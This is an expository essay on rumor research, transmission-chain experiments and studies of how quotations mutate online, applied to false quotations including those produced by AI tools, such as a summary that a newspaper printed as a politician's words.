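# How False Quotations Spread: Rumor Research and AI-Fabricated Attributions

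## What rumors, misquotations and fabricated attributions are

A fabricated attribution credits a person, real or invented, with words or work that the person never produced. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce them both on request and by accident. In April 2026 the New York Times wrongly reported that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, had told defectors to "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". As Cyca (2026) recounts in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest remarks, and the tool had presented a summary of his views as a quotation.

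Psychologists and sociologists have studied for most of a century how unverified claims arise, change and spread. Whether their findings apply to a sentence like that one depends on what kind of thing a false quotation is.

### Rumor and its neighbors

The usual definition of rumors comes from the psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), who define them in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". "Instrumentally relevant" means that the people who pass the claim on find it useful. According to DiFonzo and Bordia, rumors arise in ambiguous or threatening situations and help people make sense of them and manage the risk. "Unverified" means that the evidence behind the claim is weak, so the claim may be true or false. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, one rumor falsely held that the Allies had destroyed the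 city with a fine gasoline mist, and another correctly held that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles.

DiFonzo and Bordia define gossip as evaluative talk about individuals and their private affairs. It bonds a group, excludes people from it and teaches its norms, and it may rest on good evidence. An urban legend is a story with a plot and usually a moral. Tellers change its details to fit as it moves from town to town, whereas a rumor belongs to one place and time.

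False quotations occur in more than one of these genres. One of DiFonzo and Bordia's examples of a rumor is the claim that John Kerry had named John 16:3 as his favorite Bible verse. One of their legends is the story that George Washington said "I cannot tell a lie" when he confessed to chopping down a cherry tree. Fabricated attribution is therefore a way for a claim of any genre to be false, rather than a separate genre alongside rumor, gossip and legend. This limits how far rumor research applies to false quotations. An invented remark attributed to a politician during a dispute fits the definition of rumor well, but an uplifting line falsely credited to a dead scientist fits it badly, since nobody needs the line to manage a threat.

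Misinformation and disinformation are defined by falsity and intent, whereas rumor is defined by evidence. In the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* framework, misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation is false information that people knowingly share to cause harm. The Times's sentence was misinformation. It would have been disinformation if a rival campaign had published it, knowing it was false, to damage Poilievre. Older psychology papers use "misinformation" more narrowly, for a false detail that a witness encounters after an event and that distorts their memory. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted 118 academic papers using the term in 2011 and 3,380 in 2023, most of the later ones about social media and the pandemic rather than memory.

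### The three parts of a quotation

A quotation consists of the words, the named speaker, and a pointer to the occasion or document they come from, such as "in a speech in March". Linguists often divide it instead into a source, a content and a cue, which is the phrase (typically a verb like "said" or "argued") that ties the speaker to the words. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (Martel, Newell and colleagues, 2019) uses this division to measure partisan slant. For checking whether a quotation is genuine, the pointer matters more than the verb because it shows where to look. It is the visible part of the quotation's provenance, the full record of where a statement came from and how it changed along the way.

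Suppose that a mayor named Pratt speaks about a damaged bridge at a council meeting on 3 March.

| Version | What the newspaper prints | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate quotation | At the 3 March meeting, Pratt said: "The bridge stays closed until the engineers tell me it is safe." | Nothing |
| Misquotation | At the 3 March meeting, Pratt said: "The bridge stays closed until I decide it is safe." | The words |
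| Misattribution | At the 3 March meeting, Doyle, the deputy mayor, said: "The bridge stays closed until the engineers tell me it is safe." | The speaker |
| Full fabrication | At the 3 March meeting, Pratt said: "Anyone who wants that bridge open can learn to swim." | The pointer: the meeting holds no original |

The words in the last row are also false, but unlike with a misquotation, a checker who plays the recording of the meeting finds nothing that the printed sentence could have distorted. A misquotation alters something the speaker did say, whereas a misattribution credits the speaker with someone else's words. Misattribution is the error to expect when source memory fails, meaning that people remember what was said but not who said it.

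### Hard cases

Reporters often put paraphrases inside quotation marks. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared printed quotations with tape recordings. In national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates, 40 percent of the quotations were not verbatim. Only 10 percent of the quotations by Arizona newspaper reporters and the university's own writers were verbatim, the Deseret News reported in 1991. Most of the changes were trivial, and Lehrer attributed them to memory, since people remember the exact wording of about a clause and after that keep only the meaning.

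Journalists continued to quote inexactly even when speeches were recorded. The linguist Mark Liberman checked press quotations from a speech by the presidential candidate Mitt Romney that was on C-SPAN the same day, and found that all of them were approximate (*Approximate quotations*, Language Log, 2012). The Washington Post quoted Romney in 2012 as saying "that's the direction we're going", where the recording has "that's the direction we're headed in", although a Post editor had told the Los Angeles Times, for *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, that at the Post "you do not change quotes".

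These are all misquotations, harmless or not, but American libel law is less strict. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations that the writer Janet Malcolm attributed to him but that appeared nowhere in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a change beyond correcting grammar makes a quotation false only if it materially changes the meaning. That test is sensible for judging damage to a reputation, but it is wrong for studying how words change, because harmless alterations make up most of the evidence.

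The two tests can therefore give different results, since a misquotation may be libelous and a fabrication may be a fair summary of what the speaker believes. The sentence in the Times was a fabrication because it condensed Poilievre's views and had no original sentence behind it, and it would still have been one if he had agreed with every word. It was not an especially fair summary either. He had proposed letting constituents petition to remove members who switch parties. Some cases are borderline. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying "I was like an intellectual gigolo", but on the tape he says that his seniors found him "a private asset but a public liability". The tape has the thought but not the memorable phrase. Misquotation seems the better label, but Masson called it fabrication, which is not unreasonable.

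A composite quote joins pieces from different places. One blog joined three parts of Romney's speech across gaps of 466 and 152 words, marked the gaps with dots, and roughly kept his meaning. Malcolm's cut in another passage changed the meaning. In print, Masson's superior urges him to keep silent because it is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that "he had the wrong man". On the tape, the superior also hints that silence might get Masson his job back before Masson makes that comment. Without the hint, Masson seems to be rejecting honor rather than a bargain, though the words are all his own. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a PBS memo to producers, advises them never to break up the subject, verb and object of a sentence or swap in parts from elsewhere in an interview. That is a good place to draw the line between editing and fabrication. A sentence with its subject from one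 answer and its verb from another is a fabrication even if every word in it is genuine, because the speaker never said that sentence.

Some fabricated attributions credit a claim to an expert who does not exist. *FactAppeal* (2025) uses separate labels for the source of a news claim, whether the article names that source, and attributes such as a title or office that serve as credentials. A forger or a language model can make up the source, the name and the credentials. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist and, according to Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*, suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a different name. Because the named author did not exist, the column is a fabricated attribution even if everything in it is true.

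An invented reference may not quote anyone. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a summer reading list, written with AI, that credited real authors with nonexistent books. A reference gives an author, title and date mainly so that readers can find a document, and if the reference is invented, that document doesn't exist.

### Terms for copying

A transmission chain is an experiment in which each person passes on to the next what they received from the previous person. Because the experimenter has the original and every retelling, they can see at which step a detail vanished or changed. Early chains gave rumor research the terms leveling (loss of detail), sharpening (emphasis on the details that remain) and assimilation (reshaping those details to fit what the teller expects).

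A cascade is all the copies of a post that descend from one starting point. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter. In their example, if ten people post a claim separately and nobody reposts it, the claim has ten cascades of size one. They use "rumor" for any claim that spreads, including claims that fact-checkers have since confirmed, so their definition is wider than DiFonzo and Bordia's.

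A variant is one of the exact wordings in which a claim circulates. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed a Facebook post that began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". Users copied one variant more than 470,000 times. They copied another, which began with "thinks that" so that it would read as a sentence after the user's name, 60,000 times.

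The mutation rate is the share of copies that change the wording instead of reproducing it exactly:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{copies with a new edit}}{\text{all copies}}$$

The health care post had a mutation rate μ of 0.11, so 89 percent of its copies were exact. A low mutation rate keeps a quotation's wording stable, whether or not the named speaker ever said it.

### Why a false quotation may not behave like a rumor

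People often pass on a rumor with a warning such as "I'm not sure that this is true, but". A quotation comes without such a warning, and its quotation marks look like evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in Masson's case that quotation marks signal to readers that they are seeing the speaker's own words, and so "quotations add authority to the statement and credibility to the author's work". In *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (Sundar, 1998), a small experiment from the early web, 48 people read online news stories with and without quotations. They rated the stories with quotations as more credible and better in quality than otherwise identical stories without them, but not as more likable or newsworthy. The difference between quotations and rumors is still a matter of degree, because rumors can also spread without a warning. After Hurricane Katrina,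 news media reported false rumors of killings as fact because the mayor and the police chief of New Orleans had vouched for them.

A quotation also has exact wording that a checker can search for, so reading the transcripts may be enough to check it, whereas checking a rumor requires finding out what happened. A reader who had gone through Poilievre's March speeches was the first to question the quotation in the Times. Failing to find a quotation proves much less when the record is incomplete. Malcolm, for example, maintained that some of her conversations with Masson took place off tape, on walks and in cars.

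A living speaker can also deny a false quotation. Masson did, and by his own account he had objected to the magazine's fact-checker even before publication. The articles appeared in December 1983 and the Supreme Court ruled in 1991. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* entry, a jury later found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but not reckless enough for libel. Denial can therefore be slow, and dead or invented speakers cannot deny anything. It also may not undo the damage, because of the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have understood a correction.

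Apparent evidence should help a false quotation spread, while searchable wording and a speaker who can object should shorten the time it circulates. Only data can show which effect is stronger.

### The argument from rumor to quotation

The case for applying rumor research to fabricated quotations has four premises.

1. The same people pass on both. A person who repeats claims about a politician will also repeat what the politician supposedly said. But AI-made quotations often enter circulation through reporters and authors, who are supposed to check.
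2. They do it for the same motives. *Rumors during organizational change* (2013) traces rumor to three kinds of goal: finding facts, maintaining relationships and serving the self. A reader might share a damaging quotation for any of these reasons. A reporter mostly wants support for a story.
3. Quotations and rumors travel through the same channels: conversation, social media and the news. Quotations lean more heavily on writing, though, where exact copying is easy, while rumor researchers built much of their early theory on speech and memory.
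4. The regularities of rumor come from the people, motives and channels, and not from the kind of claim.

If all four premises hold, then findings about how rumors change, which ones people repeat and which corrections work should also apply to fabricated quotations. The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A claim that comes with its own evidence, has searchable wording and names a person who can object might not behave like a rumor, even when the same readers share it for the same reasons on the same sites.

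## What is lost and added when people retell a claim from memory

Much of what psychologists know about how claims change comes from transmission chains. The psychologist William Stern ran some as early as 1902, but the most famous are Frederic Bartlett's, published in *Remembering* (1932).

### The early chains

Bartlett called his method serial reproduction. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale that his British readers found strange. Each person read the text twice, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it out from memory. The next person read that version instead of the original. After ten reproductions, one chain had turned the tale into a short, ordinary account of a fight and a death, with no ghosts in it. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from what is familiar to them.

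His readers reconstructed quoted speech in the same way. In the original, a young man refuses to join a war party because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he has gone. In the tenth version, he refuses because he has an old mother at home who depends on him. The retellers presented this as the man's own words. It is a misquotation, since he did refuse but gave different reasons.

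In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied how a description changes as people pass it on by word of mouth. They reported the experiments in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in full in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. Someone described a picture, in about twenty details, to a person who could not see it. That person repeated the description to the next, and so on through six or seven people, while an audience compared each version with the picture on a screen. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officers.

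In the 11 experiments that Allport and Postman plotted, about 70 percent of the details were gone after five or six retellings, although each person spoke almost immediately after listening. The steepest loss came at the start of the chain. They named three processes behind the changes, which happen together:

- **Leveling**, the loss of detail, made the stories shorter and easier to tell. One picture showed advertising cards in a subway car. In most chains a card like this dropped out after the first retelling.
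- **Sharpening**, the emphasis on what remains, could settle on a single word. In one chain, every teller kept the unusual word "remonstrating" from a sentence about a man and a boy who was stealing.
- **Assimilation** fitted details to the tellers' interests and feelings as well as to their expectations. One picture showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, and tellers usually said that it carried medical supplies.

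The best-known example of assimilation came from a picture of a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In over half of the experiments with this picture, the last teller put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman could not tell whether this reflected hatred or only a stereotype that tellers had absorbed without thinking. Either way, the tellers kept the razor in the story but moved it to the man they expected to be holding it.

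Leveling never erased a story completely. The last two versions in a chain resembled each other more than any earlier pair did, because a short statement is easy to repeat by rote. Allport and Postman compared these final versions to wartime slogans such as "The Russians are nationalizing their women". A one-sentence quotation is already that short, so its wording may survive retelling fairly well, but leveling removes details such as the date, the occasion and any warning that came with it.

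### Objections from the field

Allport and Postman admitted that their chains differed from ordinary rumor. Their tellers had an audience, tried to be accurate, spoke without delay and had no personal stake in the story, and listeners could not ask questions. They thought all of these conditions except the ban on questions made the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors. It is doubtful that the audience did, because tellers gave about twice as many details when nobody was watching. Their caution in front of an audience probably explains part of the 70 percent figure.

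A bigger problem was that field researchers found some real rumors that did not deteriorate. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani reviews their work in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*. Theodore Caplow studied rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers in danger checked what they heard, dropped details that officers denied and stopped listening to people who had been wrong before. The same rumor also came around more than once, so they had more chances to correct it. Caplow did find that numbers became distorted.

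Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in a girls' school that linked some missing examinations to four students the principal had abruptly removed from class. The researchers found "absolutely no indication of distortion" in the rumor. This is strong evidence that retelling doesn't always garble a claim, though the rumor was short and the girls had good reason to remember it.

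Other rumors grew, as Warren Peterson and Noel Gist found when they followed the talk in a community after the murder of a 15-year-old girl. People suspected a man who had employed her as a babysitter, and they added stories about his absence from a party at the time of the crime, his marriage and facts that the police were supposedly hiding. Allport and Postman had denied that rumors snowball. To explain the disagreement, Shibutani suggested that each item may get shorter while people add more items. An experiment that passes one description along a chain of people and allows no outside talk will mostly show the shortening.

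The sociologist H. Taylor Buckner argued that whether a group corrects a rumor or makes it worse depends on the attitude, or "set", with which people receive it. An overview of rumor research from the library database company EBSCO lists his three sets as critical, uncritical and transmission. People with a critical set know enough to judge the claim and want to, so they filter out errors. People with an uncritical set cannot check it or do not want to, and they distort it. People with a transmission set do not care about the content and pass it along, much as participants in laboratory retelling experiments do. Frequent retelling within a group should therefore make a rumor more accurate if the group is critical and less accurate if it is not.

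This applies fairly directly to quotations. A reporter who has covered a politician for years may notice at once that a remark sounds wrong, but a reader who hears it from a friend has nothing to compare it with unless they look for the speech.

### Chains with conversation

Later experiments removed some of the artificial conditions. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) let participants talk freely, so listeners could ask questions. They ran 15 chains and analyzed up to ten people in each. The first person read six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, and discussed it with the second, who then discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through recordings of the conversations.

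Most of the information still disappeared. In a chain presented as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces, 13 of them reached the second position and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added 7 new pieces, 2 of which survived. Across all the chains, the chance that a piece would vanish at a given step was highest at the first two positions and then stayed near 0.2. At that rate, about half of the remaining pieces (0.8³, or 51 percent) would survive the next three retellings.

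The chains' messages also became less alike. On average, 53 percent of the pieces in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87 percent were missing at the tenth. Although all the chains started from the same articles, one ended up talking about breastfeeding and another about Greenpeace protests.

The tone of the message lasted better than its facts. Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves imply that about 11 percent of the reassuring statements remained at the tenth position in the chain, compared with about 24 percent of the alarming ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop reassurance and add alarm, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then shifted their opinions toward the tone of what they heard. If people retell speeches the same way, they will remember which side a politician took much better than what the politician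 said.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, provide a larger set of chains. They recruited 311 people, placed six in each chain, and scored how much of a story each person retold on a scale from 0 to 30. Their main question was whether chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more information than chains that did not, and they found no such difference. For a fictional story in the non-autistic chains, their model gives the expected score of the person at position *n* as

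$$S(n) = S(1) - 5.29 \ln n$$

By this formula, the score falls by about 3.7 points between the first person and the second, but by only about 1 point between the fifth and the sixth. A factual passage gave a similar curve with a slightly smaller coefficient, 4.57. The steep early drop that Allport and Postman found therefore also appears in a much larger sample and without the audience they used.

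The experiments agree less about which details survive. Allport and Postman believed that tellers keep the facts that interest them and that hold the story together. But in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), repeated summarizing of medical abstracts most damaged the reporting of the studies' outcomes and conclusions. Facts about the participants survived better, even though readers need them less. A qualification can disappear even when it matters more than the detail that replaces it.

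### Hedges and sources

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "about" or "I think", that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012), people listened to spontaneous speech that contained precise quantities, some of them hedged. When they retold a conversation, they were less likely to report the hedged quantities than the unhedged ones. When they answered questions alone, hedges did not hurt their memory, and they remembered hedged details better than details marked with the filler word "like". They apparently left hedged details out of their retellings because they judged them too unreliable to repeat.

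Some people responsibly choose not to repeat a claim they doubt. Because hedged claims then stop circulating, the claims that remain sound more certain, even if no teller ever removes a hedge. This also weakens the idea that people turn doubtful claims into firm ones by forgetting the doubt.

Other experiments did find that tellers pass on a claim without the doubt. In chains described in Management Issues' *heard it through the grapevine*, the marketing researcher David Dubois and colleagues started a rumor about worm meat at a restaurant. Tellers did not mention that they had questioned it, and people later in the chain took it as fact and became much less willing to eat there. When the researchers passed along a favorable recommendation of a hotel, it stayed favorable, but people became less certain of it and less interested in booking. Tellers pass on the claim but lose track of how certain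 the earlier speaker was, so it can sound more or less certain when retold. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, report a similar loss in chains of language models, where hedges and quotations had half-lives of only one to three steps.

*It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) has the best measurements of what happens to the source when people retell a rumor. Participants imagined that a friend told them a rumor, for example that a serial killer was in town, and named a source, such as another friend whose father was a police officer on the case. They typed what they would tell their best friend, who then asked how they knew, so everyone had a direct invitation to name the source.

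Even so, 36.5 percent of the people who had heard a credible source failed to pass it on. Only 3.1 percent of the people who had heard no credible source invented one. If those rates applied at every step, the share *s* of retellings with a credible source would change as follows:

$$s_{n+1} = 0.635\,s_n + 0.031\,(1 - s_n)$$

If everyone initially attributes a rumor to a credible source, the share who do so falls to about 41 percent after two retellings and 28 percent after three, and eventually settles near 8 percent. The researchers excluded people who named no identifiable source, so the real loss of credible attributions is probably larger.

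Participants also shortened the chain of people who had passed the rumor to them. Someone who heard it from a friend, who had heard it from a friend whose father was an officer, would often leave out one of the friends, so the officer always seemed to be about two steps away, however far the rumor had traveled. One participant heard from "a friend of a friend" that milk had made people ill, and then wrote that a friend of a friend had caught the illness.

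However, a chain in which each person hears a claim only once overstates the loss. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes an experiment in which people who learned from two demonstrators passed on more than people who learned twice from the same one. Altay and colleagues simulated this for rumors. In their data, a person who heard the "credible friend of a friend" attribution passed it on with probability 0.45. While the attribution is rare, its frequency is multiplied each round by roughly 0.45 times the number of people each listener hears from. This multiplier is 0.9 with two tellers, so the attribution dies out, and 1.35 with three, so it persists. Hearing a rumor from several people can therefore preserve its source if some of them still mention it.

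### Prediction 1

These experiments support a prediction about quotations: **people lose markers such as "in effect" or "according to a summary" in the first retellings, while they keep the speaker's name and the gist, and so they come to pass on a paraphrase as the speaker's own words.**

Suppose a newsletter reports that, according to a summary of the council meeting, Mayor Pratt in effect told drivers to be patient. A reader tells a colleague that Pratt in effect told drivers to be patient. The colleague tells someone else that Pratt told drivers to be patient. That person posts that Pratt said, "Be patient."

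There is good evidence that tellers lose the most at the beginning of a chain, drop credible sources about twelve times as often as they invent them, and fail to pass on doubt. But the experiments tested hedged quantities and named informants, not the phrase "in effect". Allport and Postman found that labels at the start of a story, such as "This is a battle scene", tended to last. A marker such as "according to a summary" might therefore survive longer at the front of a sentence than in the middle, although it does less than "battle scene" to help a listener picture what follows.

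The last step, in which someone adds quotation marks, has the least evidence behind it. Listeners usually cannot hear where a paraphrase ends and a quotation begins, so a person who writes down a spoken claim has to decide where the quotation marks go, if anywhere. The experiments do not show how often people get this wrong.

The prediction fails if most people who repeat a paraphrase keep its marker, or if they leave out the whole claim because the marker makes them doubt it. It does not apply where the quotation marks were there from the start, as in the Poilievre case, where the AI tool presented its summary to the reporter as a quotation, without a marker.

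## How quoted words change when they are copied online

Three studies of quotations and one of copied Facebook posts found that people change the text they copy online, though in fewer ways than they change spoken stories. They make these changes even though they can copy a sentence exactly with a few keystrokes, and quotation marks generally imply that they have. Stories retold from memory lose most of their details within a few retellings.

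### Quotations on blogs and news sites

In *Memes Online*, Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011) chose to study quotations because they expected people to change them less than any other kind of text. They used MemeTracker, a collection of quotations that other researchers had gathered from blogs and news sites between August 2008 and April 2009. A program had sorted about 310,000 distinct quotations into some 71,000 clusters, each meant to hold the variants of one original.

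They distinguished two kinds of change. Reframing trims or adds words at the ends of a quotation, so the shorter version appears intact in the longer one. Alteration is any other change, such as a synonym, a misspelling or a word dropped from the middle. A trimmed quotation may lose an important qualification but still contains only the speaker's words, whereas an altered one is a misquotation.

Simmons and colleagues' most striking example comes from Barack Obama's speech accepting the Democratic nomination in August 2008. Obama said that his opponent John McCain liked to say he would follow Osama bin Laden to the gates of Hell, but "won't even follow him to the cave where he lives". The wording was wrong in 84 percent of the mentions, for instance "go to the cave". Simmons and colleagues thought that people blogging during the speech had introduced the mistake and that others had copied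 it. If so, few writers had worked from the speech itself.

A likelier explanation is that most of the people who misquoted Obama were probably copying his prepared text, directly or at second hand. ABC News' *Barack Obama Makes History as First African American Nominee* (2008) gives the text as prepared for delivery, supplied by the campaign, and the line there reads "won't even go to the cave where he lives". A transcript made from the audio, Obama's *Democratic Convention Presidential Nomination Acceptance Address* (2008), has "follow him", so Obama apparently departed from his script. The 84 percent is therefore poor evidence that bloggers garble what they hear, and better evidence that writers rarely check a quotation against the recording or do not mind slight differences.

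To compare blogs with mainstream news sites, Simmons and colleagues used only posts that linked to the page they quoted. Blogs were more likely to copy a quotation exactly. News sites more often shortened or extended quotations, perhaps for readability or because reporters had gone back for more of the original. Changes made by blogs were about 5 percent more likely to be alterations than changes made by news sites.

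People also quoted prominent sites less exactly. The number of citations a site received correlated at 0.45 with the share of those citations that changed the quotation (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The size of the change, in characters, had no such relation to prominence. Part of the correlation could be an artifact, because if most copies are exact, most sites cited only once will show no changes, while a site with hundreds of citations will almost certainly show some. Still, there is no evidence in these data that a newspaper's prestige makes people quote it more carefully.

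Quotations copied from sites that connected otherwise separate groups of blogs also varied more in length (a correlation of 0.43). Different communities apparently kept different parts of the same quotation.

### Copying the source or copying a copy

Quotations grew longer in the day or so before attention peaked, stayed at about the same length during the peak and then became shorter. Shorter versions were also more popular than longer ones. To explain these patterns, Simmons and colleagues adapted an urn model, an old device from probability theory. Someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with a new ball of the same color, so colors that come up early tend to multiply. In the adapted model, the balls are copies of a quotation, and each new writer does three things:

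1. The writer chooses either the source or one of the copies already in circulation.
2. The writer cuts the chosen text at two random points and keeps the middle, which may be the whole text.
3. The writer publishes the result, which later writers can then copy.

The chance of choosing an item is proportional to its weight. At step *t*, the weights of the source and of a copy *i* that appeared at step *tᵢ* are

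$$w_{\text{source}} = \alpha e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad w_i = (1-\alpha)\,e^{-\beta (t-t_i)}$$

Simmons and colleagues ran the simulation with α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so copies lose their appeal much faster than the source does. At step 100, the source has a weight of 0.12 and a copy from the previous step has a weight of 0.72, so a writer is six times as likely to choose that copy. A copy 19 steps old has about the same weight as the source, and one 50 steps old has almost none. If each step adds one copy, all the copies together outweigh the source by about 60 to 1. In this model, writers often quote the source early on but nearly always quote a copy later.

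This simple process reproduced both the rise and fall in length and the popularity of short versions. But the model leaves out word replacements and misspellings. It also lets writers cut at any point, even where the result would be nonsense, so it produces many more variants than real writers did.

The same patterns might arise if everyone quoted the source directly but early writers were more thorough than later ones. To check, Simmons and colleagues collected 8,091 blog posts that linked to 125 New York Times stories and removed the 4.8 percent that cited one another, which left posts one step away from the source. Quotations in these posts also got shorter over time, but less sharply than in MemeTracker, and they did not lengthen first. This supports the idea that repeated copying caused most of the shortening in MemeTracker, but the test is indirect because bloggers could paste from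 a Times story, whereas many MemeTracker quotations began as speech.

### Which words people change

Omodei, Poibeau and Cointet (2012), in *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis*, analyzed six months of the same data and distinguished single-word changes from large cuts. In one example, Carly Fiorina, the former head of Hewlett-Packard, said that Republicans would not stand by during sexist attacks on Sarah Palin and that women were "sensitized and outraged" by such treatment. The full statement appeared 16 times, while the most common version, which kept only the part about the party, appeared 56 times.

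On the curve that Omodei and colleagues fitted, new one-word variants appeared most often in quotations of about eight words, at a rate of about 0.9 percent, compared with about 0.4 percent for long quotations. They suggest that people remember very short quotations accurately and paste long ones, but often retype those in between from memory. The rate of large cuts rose with quotation length and leveled off at about 2 percent beyond 20 words. Quotations that long usually contain more than one statement that can stand alone.

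Proper names were more than twice as unstable as the average word. Some changes were misspellings, but writers also switched between forms of a name, such as "Sarah Palin", "Gov. Palin" and "Gov. Sarah Palin". Omodei and colleagues measured changes to names inside the quotation marks, but not how often writers changed the name of the speaker, which matters more for fabricated attributions.

Words that occurred more than 100 times in the collection survived in over 99 percent of closely similar versions, while rare words changed more often. Lerique and Roth (2016), in *The semantic drift of quotations in blogspace*, found a similar pattern when one word replaced another. Writers tended to swap words that are hard to recall in word-list experiments for easier ones. Most substitutes had a similar meaning but expressed a slightly different attitude. For example, McCain's "I admire Senator Obama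 and his accomplishments" became the cooler "I respect Senator Obama".

MemeTracker does not record who copied whom, so Lerique and Roth had to infer the source of each change from wording and dates. Their results held under all 16 sets of assumptions they tried. After they filtered out minor spelling changes, abbreviations and probable errors, 6,177 word substitutions remained from about 2.6 million mentions, or one for every 420. The filters also removed some genuine substitutions, but replacing a word still seems to be much rarer than shortening a quotation.

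Another weakness of this research is how it groups quotations. When two judges examined a sample of Omodei and colleagues' families, they accepted only 58 percent of the quotations as belonging together, compared with 47 percent for MemeTracker's own clusters. This problem affects the findings on single-word changes less than those on cuts, because two sentences that differ by one word are very likely to be related.

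### Copying on Facebook

Adamic and colleagues had better records of who copied whom. Between April 2009 and October 2011, many Facebook users passed messages on by pasting them into their own status updates, because Facebook did not yet have a button for sharing them. The researchers traced 4,087 of these messages, which they call memes, through more than 460 million posts. They compared each post with earlier ones by the user's friends and classed it as a copy if it matched any of them and a mutation if it matched none.

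If the health care message's mutation rate of 0.11 applies at every step, each copy has a 0.89 chance of being exact, and the chance that a chain of ten successive copies contains no change at all is

$$0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$$

Half of copying chains would still carry the exact original after six steps, and about 31 percent would after ten. In the retelling experiments, little of a story's wording lasted that long. The changes were often trivial, such as asking people to keep the message up for "the next 24 hours" instead of "the rest of the day".

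People changed the ends of a message more than the middle. On average, a run of four words from the middle of the most popular version survived in 70 percent of the other versions, compared with 59 percent for the first four words and 50 percent for the last four. Users may have missed the start or end when selecting the text, or edited it there after pasting. A post containing a quotation usually gives the speaker's name and the occasion at one end, so these clues to the original source may be lost more easily than the quoted words. In Allport and Postman's experiments, by contrast, opening labels tended to last, presumably because people were retelling a story from memory rather than copying text.

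#### Why a few versions dominate

Most variants had very few copies, and a handful had enormous numbers. Adamic and colleagues explain this with the Yule process, which the statistician Udny Yule published in 1925 and which biologists have used to model how many species a genus contains. The process starts with a single post. At each step, every existing post is equally likely to be copied next. The copy is exact with probability 1 − μ, and with probability μ it contains an edit and starts a new variant. In this model, no variant is more appealing than any other, so a variant becomes popular only by starting early and being lucky.

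After a long time, the probability that a variant has at least *y* copies is

$$\Pr(Y \ge y) = (1+r)\,\frac{\Gamma(1+r)\,\Gamma(y)}{\Gamma(y+1+r)}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The paper prints the first factor as *r* instead of 1 + *r*, but then the probability of having at least one copy would not equal 1. When mutation is very rare, the formula reduces to 1/*y*, so one variant in a hundred reaches 100 copies. At the health care message's mutation rate of 0.11, about 53 percent of variants would appear in only one post, and about one in 170 would reach 100 copies.

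The prediction fitted well. Among messages that spread mainly between friends, copies were distributed more evenly across variants when the mutation rate was higher (the correlation between mutation rate and inequality was −0.97). The exceptions were mostly games that asked people to add something of their own, such as their place of birth.

People copied some wordings more often than others. Adamic and colleagues looked for four-word phrases that appeared in only some variants of a message, and compared how often people copied the variants with and without each phrase.

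| Phrase | Average copies, relative to variants without it |
|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 times |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 times |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 times |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 times |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 times |

Message variants with a challenge of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who … will" averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 for variants overall. In 102 of the 144 messages that had such a variant, the person who added the challenge had already used it in another message or had a friend who had. The challenge may not have caused the extra copying, since variants containing it may have differed in other ways. The comparison is also of little use for understanding quotations, which seldom come with instructions to repost.

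### Do popular versions change less?

Omodei and colleagues concluded that people change popular quotations less often. On their fitted curve, the rate of new single-word variants falls from about 1 percent after 10 mentions to about 0.03 percent after 1,000. They suggest that people who have seen a quotation many times know its wording, or that popular quotations are easier to copy. Adamic and colleagues found that people were just as likely to alter popular variants as unpopular ones when copying them, and that the rate at which people altered a message stayed constant over time.

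The two studies counted mutations differently. Omodei and colleagues counted a changed version as a mutation only if nobody in the data had published it before. If a hundred people independently turned "defense" into "defence", the first counted as a mutation and the other 99 as exact copies. Adamic and colleagues compared each post only with those of the user's friends, so the same edit could count as a new mutation each time someone in an unconnected circle made it.

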